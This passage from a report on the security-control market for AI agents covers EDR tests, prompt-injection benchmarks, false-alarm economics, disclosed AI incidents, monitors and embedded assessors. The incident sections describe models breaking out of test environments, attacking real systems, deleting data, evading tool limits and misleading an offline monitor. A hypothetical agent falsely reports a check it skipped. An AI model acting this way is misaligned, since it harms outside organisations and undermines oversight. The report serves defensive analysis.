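The sample was also limited because Hubback chose interviewees for their expertise, and they came mostly from Britain and the United States, with financial firms the most heavily represented. Garrison Technology, a security vendor, paid for Hubback's time. The company stood to gain from the study's conclusions, because the study recommends more rigorous testing and lists Garrison among the vendors that already serve the most demanding government customers. Hubback asked open questions first, then suggested that the underlying problem was economic, and everyone who had seen a problem with the technology agreed. People often agree with a plausible explanation from an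 interviewer, so this unanimity adds little evidence.

None of the interviewees could point to a common definition of what makes a security product effective, and many hadn't thought about the question before. One said that when the more secure products didn't sell, "security engineers work on 'sell-able' products instead of working on effective products". This is a single anonymous remark, but few other sources describe engineers changing their work for commercial reasons. The same shift would have to happen if market categories keep agent controls from being built.

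Hubback called security a lemons market. Another speaker on the 2022 panel objected that vendors aren't trying to build lemons, and argued that customers' systems are so complex that a single tool can hardly live up to its marketing. That argument is closer to Grigg's market for silver bullets, since it implies that neither the vendor nor the customer knows how well the product will work for that customer.

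About two-thirds of the interviewees proposed the same remedy, independent tests with public results. The EDR market already had such a test.

### MITRE's public tests

MITRE is an American non-profit that runs research programmes for the federal government. Its ATT&CK framework catalogues the techniques that real attackers use, and since 2019 MITRE has used it to test EDR products in its ATT&CK Evaluations. Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* describes the process from inside MITRE. A team studies the methods of a real hacking group, builds a model of a company's network and attacks it the way that group would, while each vendor's product is used to detect the attack. MITRE records what the product detected at every step and publishes the results.

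Vendors volunteer for MITRE's test and learn in advance which hacking group it will imitate. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) compares the test to an open-book exam and notes that vendors can also adjust their products during it. This format suits a programme meant partly to help vendors improve, but it makes the results a poor guide to how a product would handle an attack the vendor hadn't prepared for.

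MITRE's evaluations contain no "scores, rankings, or ratings", according to MITRE Engenuity's *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations*. Vendors calculate their own scores. In 2022, SentinelOne reported detecting 108 of 109 steps, or 99%. In 2023, Palo Alto Networks claimed the only perfect score, while CrowdStrike and Microsoft also reported 100%. These claims were compatible because the companies were counting different things. If a product raises a clear alert for 80 of an attack's 100 steps and only stores some raw data about the other 20, its vendor can report 80% by counting only alerts, or 100% by counting any trace of the attack.

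Journalists also publicized vendors' results. TechSpective's *Who Wins the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* (2022) warned readers that MITRE doesn't rank vendors, but also credited Cybereason with perfect scores in nearly every aspect.

A product can also score 100% while generating far more alerts than its competitors. In the 2025 round, Sophos announced that it had detected and raised useful alerts for 100% of the steps in both attacks. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reported that Sophos had generated hundreds of alerts, while CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET had needed only a handful for each attack. Sophos was also one of three vendors that blocked harmless activity in a test for false alarms. A small security team might well prefer a product that missed a step or two but produced few enough alerts to review. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations*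 (2025) quotes Allie Mellen, a Forrester analyst who had warned a year earlier that vendors reach 100% by selecting favourable results or by using settings that no real customer would want.

MITRE had tried to discourage this in 2024 by starting to record the volume of alerts and adding more harmless activity. According to Techzine, some vendors set their products to raise an alert for nearly everything. A few participants scored very highly, but two-thirds detected fewer than half of the steps.

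### The vendors that withdrew

Participation was already falling by then. The enterprise test had 30 participants in 2022, 29 or 30 in 2023 (sources differ), 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft announced in June 2025 that it would not take part that year, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks did the same on 12 September.

Their stated reasons were almost identical. Selvaraj (2025), in *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, wrote that Microsoft wanted to focus on its internal security programme and new products. SentinelOne (2025) wanted its engineers to work on customer projects and speed up its product plans. Palo Alto Networks also cited product development, and said that it had detected 100% of techniques in the previous two rounds and still took part in other companies' tests.

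Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, accepted that the test took a lot of work. He also told Infosecurity Magazine, for *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), that MITRE might have made it too hard that year and that a forum where vendors helped set its goals had lapsed. An engineering director at CrowdStrike, which did take part in 2025, called the evaluations "vendor theater" that had become a way to win publicity.

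The vendors' explanation is plausible, but there is also a commercial one. Once several companies can advertise 100%, a leading vendor has more to lose than to gain, because another perfect result wins few new customers and a poor one gives rivals something to quote. Microsoft's departure may also have made it easier for others to leave, since a buyer considering Microsoft could hardly hold SentinelOne's absence against it. This would be Grigg's blame-avoidance argument in reverse, but nobody outside the companies can confirm it.

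The three famous withdrawals explain only part of the decline. CrowdStrike skipped the 2024 test and returned in 2025, so at least nine of the 19 vendors from 2024 must have left for the total to fall to 11. Smaller vendors that did badly in 2024 had an obvious reason to stay away. Techzine reported that the average detection rate was almost 100% in 2025, compared with about 75% in 2022 and 73% in 2023. Products may have improved, but the average would also have risen if the weakest vendors had stopped taking part.

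In February 2026, MITRE tried to repair its relations with the industry by setting up an advisory council for the whole ATT&CK programme, with members from Microsoft, CrowdStrike and large customers such as JPMorgan Chase. MITRE (2026) stresses that the council can advise but not govern. This limits the vendors' influence over a test of their own products, but gives them little reason to return. At least one smaller vendor, Field Effect (2026), announced it would take part in that year's evaluations.

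In *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, Poireault (2026) reported in September that five larger vendors (CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos, Fortinet and Broadcom) had joined PIVOT, a rival programme from the British testing company SE Labs. Palo Alto Networks had therefore given up one public test but not public testing in general. Poireault did not name Microsoft or SentinelOne among the participants.

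PIVOT corrects some weaknesses of MITRE's approach. Vendors don't learn which hacking groups it imitates until testing ends, according to SE Labs' *Precise Insight and Visibility Of Tactics*. PIVOT also records how far an attacker got, so readers can tell a product that stopped a theft from one that only noticed it. Analysts at Gartner and Forrester will examine the evidence before publication, so test results could influence the charts that buyers consult. SE Labs ran the pilot in private but has promised to publish every vendor's full results in early 2027. Vendors that do badly will then face the same choice MITRE's participants faced after 2024.

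Other testers avoid that problem by protecting vendors from bad publicity. AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, certified nine EDR products in 2026, including one from Palo Alto Networks. It lists only products that pass, so vendors risk little by entering, but a buyer can't tell whether a missing product failed or never took the test.

### Testing controls on agents

Any public test of agent controls will probably also depend on vendors volunteering, so vendors will again enter while they expect to look good, count results in the most flattering way, and leave when the test gets harder. Large customers could counter this by refusing to buy untested products, as Debate Security recommended in 2020. The decline in vendor participation in MITRE's evaluations suggests that few did.

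Agents also make testing harder. MITRE can run the same attack against every EDR product, and the simulated computers will respond in nearly the same way each time. An accounts agent that reads the same malicious invoice ten times might follow the hidden instruction in three runs and ignore it in seven, so a fair comparison of two guardrails needs many runs. The results may also no longer apply if the model's developer releases a new version a month later. Liles (2026), in *The times, they are a-changing*, a post for Cisco's security research group, argues that independent testing should become continuous because AI is changing attacks so quickly. Cisco sells security products and took part in PIVOT's pilot, so it would share the extra work. Continuous testing would take even more of the engineering time that Microsoft and others said they couldn't spare.

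The most serious difficulty for agents may be an older one, that malicious actions can look like legitimate work. In 2025, MITRE had to drop one of its seven protection tests, in which an attacker changed the settings that determine which sign-in systems a company trusts. According to Forrester, the malicious changes were too hard to distinguish from an administrator's legitimate work. Most of what an accounts agent does poses the same problem. It uses the same tool and permissions to change a supplier's bank details for a thief as it does for the supplier. A tester can score a control fairly only if the test gives the control some way to find out whose account it is.

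## How the controls perform in tests and incidents

Guardrails are among the most widely offered controls for AI agents, and researchers seem to have tested them more than any other kind. They stop many attacks, but some also block a lot of legitimate work. In one widely used test, a simpler control that nobody needs to buy did better than guardrails.

### Tests of guardrails

That test is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang, Balunović and colleagues, 2024), from ETH Zurich and the startup Invariant Labs. It gives an agent 97 tasks, such as handling email, booking travel and making bank transfers, and plants hostile instructions in some of the text the agent reads. The researchers measured how often the agent obeyed the attacker and how often it finished its user's task. The approximate results for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, were:

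| Control | Tasks finished when nobody attacks | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | Roughly half |
| Protect AI's prompt injection classifier | 41% | 8% |
| Tool filter | 72% | 7% |

The classifier prevented most of the attacks, but it mistook many harmless messages for attacks, so the agent finished about three-fifths as many tasks as before.

With the tool filter, the model chooses the tools it needs before it reads any outside text, and the framework withholds the rest. An accounts agent that only had to list this week's invoices would have no payment tool to misuse. The filter can't stop an attack that needs the same tools as the task, which was the case in about 17% of the tests. Paying the printing firm's invoice requires the payment tool, so the filter wouldn't have prevented the €4,200 loss.

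Models newer than GPT-4o are better at ignoring hidden instructions. However, the classifier runs separately from the agent's model, so a better model wouldn't reduce the classifier's false alarms.

Protect AI's own figures for this classifier look much better. In a test on about 20,000 prompts, it caught 99.7% of the attacks and classified about 95% of all prompts correctly. About half the prompts were attacks, so nearly all the errors were false alarms, which implies a false alarm rate of about 9%. An agent reads many pieces of text during one task, and each one can set off a false alarm. If it reads five harmless messages, each with a 9% chance of being flagged, the chance that all five get through is 0.91⁵, or 62%. The resulting loss is close to the loss of finished tasks in AgentDojo, though the two tests used different text and the match may be partly luck. The vendor's figures and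 the independent ones can both be right, because Protect AI counted prompts and AgentDojo counted finished tasks.

False alarm rates also vary a lot between products. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, compared the guardrails built into three unnamed AI platforms in *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* (2025). Two of them blocked just over 90% of 123 attacks, but one also blocked about 13% of 1,000 harmless prompts, while the other blocked less than 1%. The third platform blocked only about half the attacks and almost no harmless prompts. A buyer who saw only the detection rates would think the first two products were equally good. This is weaker evidence about agents than AgentDojo because the test used chat prompts rather than agent tasks, and Palo Alto Networks sells its own guardrail.

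Results also depend on how hard the attacker tries. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. The developers of most of these defences had reported almost no successful attacks.

### Controls without a public test

There are far fewer public tests of the other categories. There seems to be no public comparison of how well agent identity products, gateways, observability tools or rollback products prevent or repair harm. The Agent Security Index hasn't yet published its lab tests, and MITRE's evaluations don't cover these products.

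Some of the missing tests would be fairly easy to design. A tester could stage the theft of €4,200 from a simulated company and check whether each observability product's records include the sentence that misled the agent. To test rollback, the tester could recreate HYCU's example of a wrongly downgraded sales opportunity and count how many later, correct changes each product erased. These tests would also go out of date more slowly than tests of guardrails, because no attacker is trying to defeat a backup of sales records.

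The guardrail tests also concentrate on attacks. A rule that caught every duplicate payment would score no higher on any of them. Researchers had good reasons to focus on attacks, since prompt injection, unlike duplicate payments, is a new and difficult problem. As a result, though, buyers have public test results for the controls that security teams already buy, and almost none for controls against an agent's own mistakes.

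It is too early to say whether the controls vendors supply most are also the most effective. But AgentDojo shows that limiting an agent's tools can be as effective as a guardrail against the same attacks and interfere less with the agent's work. Vendors have little reason to advertise this, because any developer can write the limit into a framework.

### Blocking and logging

False alarms matter more than they first appear to, because most of what an agent does is harmless. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. That makes 10 harmful actions and 9,990 harmless ones. A control that detects 95% of harmful actions and raises false alarms on 2% of harmless ones will produce:

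- 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 true alerts a day
- 9,990 × 0.02 = about 200 false alerts a day

Although the control is at least as accurate as its vendor promised, only about 1 alert in 22 is real. If a person needs five minutes to check each alert, checking them all takes more than 17 hours a day, which is full-time work for at least two people.

The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Situation | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | False alerts for each true one |
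|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9.5 | 200 | 21 |
| Harmful actions are 100 times rarer | 0.095 | 200 | 2,100 |
| A second check keeps 95% of true alerts and removes 95% of false ones | 9 | 10 | 1.1 |

Some companies add a second check, which works well only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two classifiers that read the same message will often both misclassify it.

A company that buys the control can let it block the suspicious actions or only record them. Blocking prevents 9.5 harmful actions a day but also interrupts 200 harmless ones. Recording interrupts nothing, but it also prevents nothing. Blocking is worth it when

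9.5 × H > 200 × F

where H is the loss from a harmful action and F is the cost of wrongly stopping a harmless one. In other words, H has to be more than about 21 times F. If each harmful action loses €4,200, blocking pays as long as a wrongly delayed payment costs less than about €200. Checking a payment usually costs far less than that, so an accounts department should want blocking, even with all the false alarms. If the average harmful action loses only €50, blocking pays only when a wrong stop costs less than €2.40, and the company would probably do better to record the alerts.

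This calculation assumes that the same person weighs the losses prevented against the false alarms. In many companies the finance department would save the €4,200, while the security team that switched on the blocking would get 200 complaints a day. That team might reasonably choose to record instead of block. A company might make the same choice if most of the harm falls on outsiders. If it bears only 5% of each €4,200 loss, blocking stops being worthwhile once a wrong stop costs more than €10. False alarms therefore make an externality worse, because the company pays for every interruption but gets only a small part of the protection.

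Vendors can respond by lowering the false alarm rate, but buyers will find that hard to verify before using the product. Vendors can also sell the control with blocking switched off and let the customer decide whether to turn it on. Either way, a narrow rule has an advantage over a classifier. A rule against paying the same invoice number twice will rarely stop a legitimate payment, so the finance team can let it block with little objection.

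### The incidents companies disclose

Incidents can reveal problems that tests leave out, but companies choose which ones to publish. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic found the incidents only by searching its records, which few companies would do. Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, could hardly have hidden a theft of $6.3 billion, but an accounts department that pays an invoice twice has no reason to disclose it. The 2026 incidents described below can therefore show how controls fail, but not how often, and they probably make dramatic failures seem more important than they are compared with ordinary ones.

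### Models that reached real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic reported on four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests, all built by the same outside partner. According to the test instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner.

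Isolation from the internet failed, and Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if it had worked as intended. Companies have been able to buy network isolation for decades, so the market already offered this control. There may have been no check that the isolation worked. For example, a program could try to reach an outside address before each test and refuse to start the test if it succeeded. Such a check is about as simple as the duplicate-payment check and would be similarly hard to sell as a product.

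However, isolation is not always possible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unauthorised actions in that test too.

Logging didn't prevent the harm, even though each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which left plenty of time to intervene. Anthropic kept transcripts of the runs but discovered the incidents only when it searched the transcripts later. The fourth incident took place in January, and Anthropic found it in August, after an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it.

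Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan, which looked for signs of internet access rather than harm, picked out 9.2 million (1.9%) for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as severe. At one minute per transcript, human reviewers would have needed about 85 working years to review the 9.2 million. AI reviewers could make logs much more useful, although this search took place months after some of the damage.

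### Would other controls have caught them?

Anthropic also ran some of its existing controls on the transcripts of the three incidents it had studied in depth. The figures show the share of each model's actions or turns that a control would have blocked or flagged:

| Control | When it acts | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | During the session, which they can end | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
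| Auto mode in Claude Code | Before each action | 66% | 7% | 55% |
| Offline monitor | Afterwards | About 1% | Flagged, no rate given | About 50% |

The cyber classifiers look best because one flagged turn is enough to end a session, but they would have stopped the tests almost immediately, since the instructions described an exercise in attacking a computer. Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers or auto mode in cybersecurity tests because they raise too many false alarms, even though it makes these controls and knows them better than any customer could.

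The offline monitor did worst on the most serious incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the messages, the tool calls and their results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%. A control inside an agent's loop has more information than a gateway, but some of that information comes from the agent and can be wrong. By contrast, the monitor caught the research model's incident only because the model had noticed the harm it had caused and written about it. A monitor might work best if it made one judgement with the reasoning and another without it, which would also be a good way to get a second check that makes different mistakes.

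These are Anthropic's own results from three unusual incidents, and they don't include false alarm rates for ordinary work. The evaluation group METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

Anthropic has since added monitors that stop a test when a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It reports that they reliably catch the behaviour seen in these incidents, though this was fairly easy to achieve because the designers already knew what had gone wrong. Still, the company had the monitors in place within weeks of its first disclosure, so technical difficulty probably wasn't the main reason it had lacked them.

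### A control that users liked less

Anthropic removed one available control before the worst incident. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately, where the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. The second version's training left these tasks out and also penalised unnecessary questions to the user. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it, expecting customers to agree.

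Anthropic had some reason to remove the extra tasks. Its safety tests showed only a small difference between the versions, within the range it had seen between earlier training runs, and weak evidence suggested that the tasks made the model lazy. Anthropic now thinks removing them was a mistake. In a later experiment, a version of the model with more of this training was less prone to the biased reasoning behind the incident.

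This is unusually direct evidence that customers' expected preferences affected a safety control. It also shows the limits of independent products. No guardrail or gateway vendor could have supplied the missing training, which had to come from the model's developer, who also had to sell the model.

Simpler precautions, such as clearer instructions, might also have helped. None of the instructions specified which systems the models were allowed to attack. When Anthropic replayed part of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet, so clearer instructions would probably not have been enough for every model.

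Outsiders bore most of the direct harm. Opus 4.7 downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records. Fifteen outside systems installed harmful software that Mythos 5 had published. Anthropic paid for the investigation and suffered bad publicity, but the affected organisations hadn't chosen the test, the model or the controls.

### Unintended actions on real websites

The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) were milder. Claude models submitted a sensitive form that they shouldn't have, ran commands on an outside server, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and described the real-world impact as minimal.

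Fortune (2026) gave more detail on one of these cases in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reporting that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police objected that Anthropic had taken two months to find and report the problem.

An approval step, which many agent frameworks include for free, would have addressed this case directly. But approval doesn't suit a company that runs huge numbers of unattended automated tests. A rule that lets agents read unfamiliar websites but not send anything to them would be more practical, and a gateway can enforce a rough version of it. The rule has to cover every route to the internet, though, because the limits on the page-fetching tool worked as designed and the models still found a way around them.

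Anthropic chose a blunter solution and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This will prevent further mistakes of this kind but makes the tests less realistic. A company whose agents handle real customers or suppliers couldn't suspend internet access without switching the agents off.

The harm was small and again fell on outsiders. The police and the other agencies had to deal with actions they hadn't asked for. No single agency lost enough to justify buying a product to protect itself from other people's agents, and Anthropic's customers lost nothing.

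### The theft from Binance

The Binance theft is different because the company that chose the controls also bore most of the loss. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the incident report Binance published on 3 November. On 20 October, attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools and an employee's compromised computer to take control of two developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to withdraw the money.

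It is unclear whether the tool counts as an AI agent, or how much difference it made. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal says the tool was the only new element in the attack. If he is right, most of the controls that failed were ordinary ones, such as those protecting employees' computers and credentials.

Products that might have helped were on sale. Agent identity products, which might have limited what the AI tool could reach, are among the most widely available. There were nine days in which monitoring products could have detected the intrusion. Binance may already have owned several of these products. After the theft, it rebuilt systems and withdrew credentials linked to the affected engineers, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026).

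Restrictions on withdrawals may have been the most useful control. Constantin reports that the attackers took 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets within four minutes. A cap on hourly withdrawals, or a delay for very large ones, could have limited the loss whatever had gone wrong earlier. Any limits Binance had in place didn't stop this theft. Companies such as Fireblocks sell withdrawal rules like these to firms that hold cryptocurrency, but as with payee checks, a security team comparing products for AI agents would be unlikely to come across them.

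Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, says the company would cover all the losses from an emergency fund and its own money. Customers still couldn't deposit or withdraw for a time. The theft suggests that controls can be missing for reasons other than the victims not being the buyers, since Binance had a lot of money, a great deal to lose and a mature market to buy from. Responsibility for the loss gives a company a reason to look for good controls, but it doesn't ensure that the company finds them, sets them up correctly or connects them to the systems that move the money.

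By 3 November, about $2.85 billion, or 45%, of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted. Binance relied on other cryptocurrency companies to freeze them, much as the accounts department would have to rely on a bank.

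## Controls without a paying buyer and who else supplies them

Other cryptocurrency companies froze part of the money stolen from Binance. Binance could not have bought that help from a security vendor. Some agent controls are similar because they need several companies to cooperate, or because they mainly protect people who aren't paying for them. Four such controls would matter to a company with an accounts agent, or to the people it deals with.

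### Protecting people outside the company

Suppose a hijacked accounts agent emails a company's customers invoices with a thief's bank account number. A control against this would have to check each invoice before it goes out. If any fraudulent ones got through, it would also have to identify and warn the recipients.

The check is easy to build because the company knows its own account number. A short program could compare that number with the one on every outgoing invoice and hold any invoice where they differ.

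Some products come close to controlling harm to outsiders. Data loss prevention software, which many companies already own, scans outgoing email for card numbers, customer lists and other information the company wants to keep private. A customer could probably add a rule about bank accounts, but the ready-made rules protect confidential information and don't check whether the company's emails are true. None of the six categories in the Agent Security Index covers harm to outsiders.

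Outsiders can buy some protection themselves. Cloudflare and its rivals sell tools that websites use to limit or block automated visitors, and some agents now sign their requests so that a website can tell whose agent is visiting. A gym could use these tools to stop a stranger's agent from tampering with its waiting list. The tools don't help against the fake invoices, which are emailed from a real supplier's own address, so the customer's email filter is unlikely to hold them.

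This gap exists mainly because the people harmed are not the ones buying the controls. Technical difficulty doesn't explain it well, and neither does the market's youth, since companies have scanned outgoing email for decades. Some companies may have written the rule themselves, though, which product catalogues wouldn't show.

The market could still fill part of the gap. If the customers owed the money, the company goes unpaid and has to argue with them about who bears the loss. Large customers can also demand the check in their contracts. But this helps only outsiders with some bargaining power. The person whom an agent removed from a gym's waiting list had no contract with the agent's user and no way to ask for a check.

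### Cancelling authority that has passed between companies

Now suppose the company hires a bookkeeping firm. The bookkeeper's agent reads the invoices and asks a payment provider's agent to pay them. If an attacker takes over the bookkeeper's agent, the company has to cancel the authority it gave, and the payment provider has to find out before the next payment. A control that did this properly would need four parts:

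1. Each request carries a signed record of who granted the authority, who passed it on, and its limits, such as €5,000 a day to approved suppliers.
2. An agent can pass on less authority than it has, but never more.
3. The company can cancel the authority in one place, and every agent further along the chain stops accepting it.
4. Someone can find the requests already in progress.

OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an internet standard from 2020, already defines access tokens that list the agent now acting and the agents that acted before it. The earlier names can help an investigator afterwards, but a system that follows the standard must not use them to decide whether to allow a request. A payment provider therefore can't use them to refuse a request that a hijacked agent handled earlier.

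Cancelling an agent's authority is harder. If every token lasts an hour, and an agent can exchange its token for a fresh one just before it expires, the bookkeeper's agent may keep its authority for an hour after the company stops issuing tokens, the payment provider's agent for two hours, and a third agent for three. A rule that no token may outlast the one it came from would limit this to one hour, and also shortening tokens to five minutes would limit it to five minutes. Both rules are simple, but every company in the chain has to follow them.

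Zeltser advises buyers to ask identity vendors how their products handle chains of delegation, and what happens to delegations in progress when the buyer revokes an agent's credentials. These products work best where one administrator controls all the accounts. Microsoft's Entra can shut the bookkeeper's agent out of the company's own systems, but not out of the payment provider's.

A vendor would struggle to charge for this control because the first customer gets little from it until its partners adopt it too. More secure versions of the internet's routing system had the same problem. It may matter just as much that the market is young. Few companies have yet let several other companies' agents act for them in a chain, so there may be little demand.

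Payment companies are the best candidates to supply the controls that no buyer pays for. In September 2025 Google published the Agent Payments Protocol, in which signed "mandates" record what a person has authorised an agent to buy. Visa and Mastercard have their own schemes for agents. These networks earn a fee on each payment and have to settle disputes about who authorised it, so they have a reason to trace authority. They also have enough influence to make other companies adopt a standard. However, their schemes cover only purchases, and a bookkeeper's agent might also change supplier records or read contracts.

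### Sharing records of incidents

If a dropped connection makes an accounts agent pay €4,200 twice, the same fault may exist at hundreds of other companies. A useful incident record would list the software versions, the sequence of steps, the loss and the fix, leave out customers' names, and be searchable by other companies.

Companies already share information about product flaws this way. CVE, a public list of security flaws that MITRE runs with US government funding, gives each flaw a number. In October, the Agent Security Index added one of these numbers to its entry for Docker's MCP gateway, noting that the flaw affected versions 0.21.0 to 0.42.1 and was fixed in 0.42.2. A company that runs the gateway can check in a minute whether its version is affected. But CVE covers security flaws in software, so it doesn't record cases where an agent misused software that had no such flaw.

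Several non-commercial schemes cover AI incidents more broadly. MITRE began one in 2024 for a group of companies that submit anonymised reports. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI developers, agreed in 2025 to tell one another about vulnerabilities and threats. The public AI Incident Database relies largely on press reports, so it mostly contains failures that companies could not keep private.

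Ordinary mistakes rarely reach any of them because the benefits of a report go mostly to other companies. Suppose a company spends €5,000 investigating a double payment and writing it up, and the report saves each of 1,000 other companies €50. The report is worth ten times its cost, but the company that paid for it gains nothing and may lose customers. A vendor could try selling subscriptions to a database of such reports, but it would need contributors before it had anything to sell, and subscribers could pass the most useful findings on to others.

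Competition does lead companies to share information about attacks. A guardrail vendor that sees a new attack on one customer can update its product for all of them. Competing security vendors have also exchanged data since 2014 through the Cyber Threat Alliance, which requires its members to contribute, and banks pay for a similar service. These arrangements will probably extend to attacks on agents. It is harder to get companies to share mistakes, such as an agent making a payment twice, because reporting one means admitting a fault rather than describing what someone else did to them.

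### Checking data that only the developer holds

Suppose the accounts agent finds that a supplier isn't on the approved list. In its reasoning, it decides to approve the supplier anyway because the Friday deadline is close, then reports that it has verified the supplier. The customer's trace may contain only that report, while the model's developer may have the full reasoning and the activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise patterns in activations, such as those that tend to accompany deception. A useful control would run such checks continuously and warn the customer without revealing the developer's secrets.

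Independent vendors mostly can't build controls that read a model's reasoning or activations. Several developers show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, and customers of closed models don't receive activations at all. Developers have commercial reasons to withhold this data, since a rival could use the reasoning to train its own model. Vendors can build these controls for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Technical difficulty is also an obstacle, since Anthropic had all the data for Mythos 5 and the model's reasoning still misled its monitor.

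Developers could fill the gap themselves by selling warnings instead of data. Customers would probably value a warning that an agent's report about a supplier contradicted its reasoning, and a developer that offered such warnings might win business from competitors that didn't. But customers would have to trust the developer to report its own model's faults.

Testing the finished model from outside is not a full substitute. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. A model may do harm inside the developer's organisation long before release, much of the risk depends on the developer's own procedures, and a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Apollo's business is evaluating AI models, so it has an interest in more work for evaluators, but Anthropic's incidents support the first two points.

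### Assessors inside the developers

Two developers have recently given outside assessors internal access. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the material would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Outsiders can instead examine the material and publish their conclusions. In November, OpenAI named Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of those pilots.

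| Assessor and developer | What it examines | Scale | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the models and the company's safety practices | One team, with employee-like access | Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine controls in training, testing or internal use | Six staff, four months | Access only within an agreed scope |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks | Covers only one part of OpenAI's testing |

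METR has delivered the most so far. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the first of METR's recent reviews, relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic checked the text. METR described the review as relatively lightweight.

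The assessments with deeper access followed on 5 November. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the assessors agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A developer would have little reason to publicise this useful disagreement unprompted.

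Readers can't check most of the grounds for these conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the assessors found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still disclose the redactions and list what it couldn't discuss. The earlier review had no redactions, but it drew on much less information. Deeper access may therefore produce better-informed conclusions that the public is less able to check.

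OpenAI's programme is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily, but argued that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's pledge. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users. Apollo secured the right to describe the limits publicly, so if it reaches no conclusion, it can explain why.

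An assessor might discover that a model tends to hide its mistakes, which would help every customer. But this work isn't aimed at how a particular company uses an agent, such as in its accounts department, so the assessor won't discover that one customer has given its agent too much access.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed with the US government to hire external auditors by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by the end of January. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one, as vendors did under the Common Criteria.

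### Charitable and public money

Donors can pay for work that has no customers. In August, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. That is more than the $40 million in disclosed funding that Software Strategies Blog had counted in March for all MCP security startups. METR's money will fund risk assessments, investigations of AI incidents and evaluations of monitoring systems, among other projects, so it is directly relevant to two of the four gaps.

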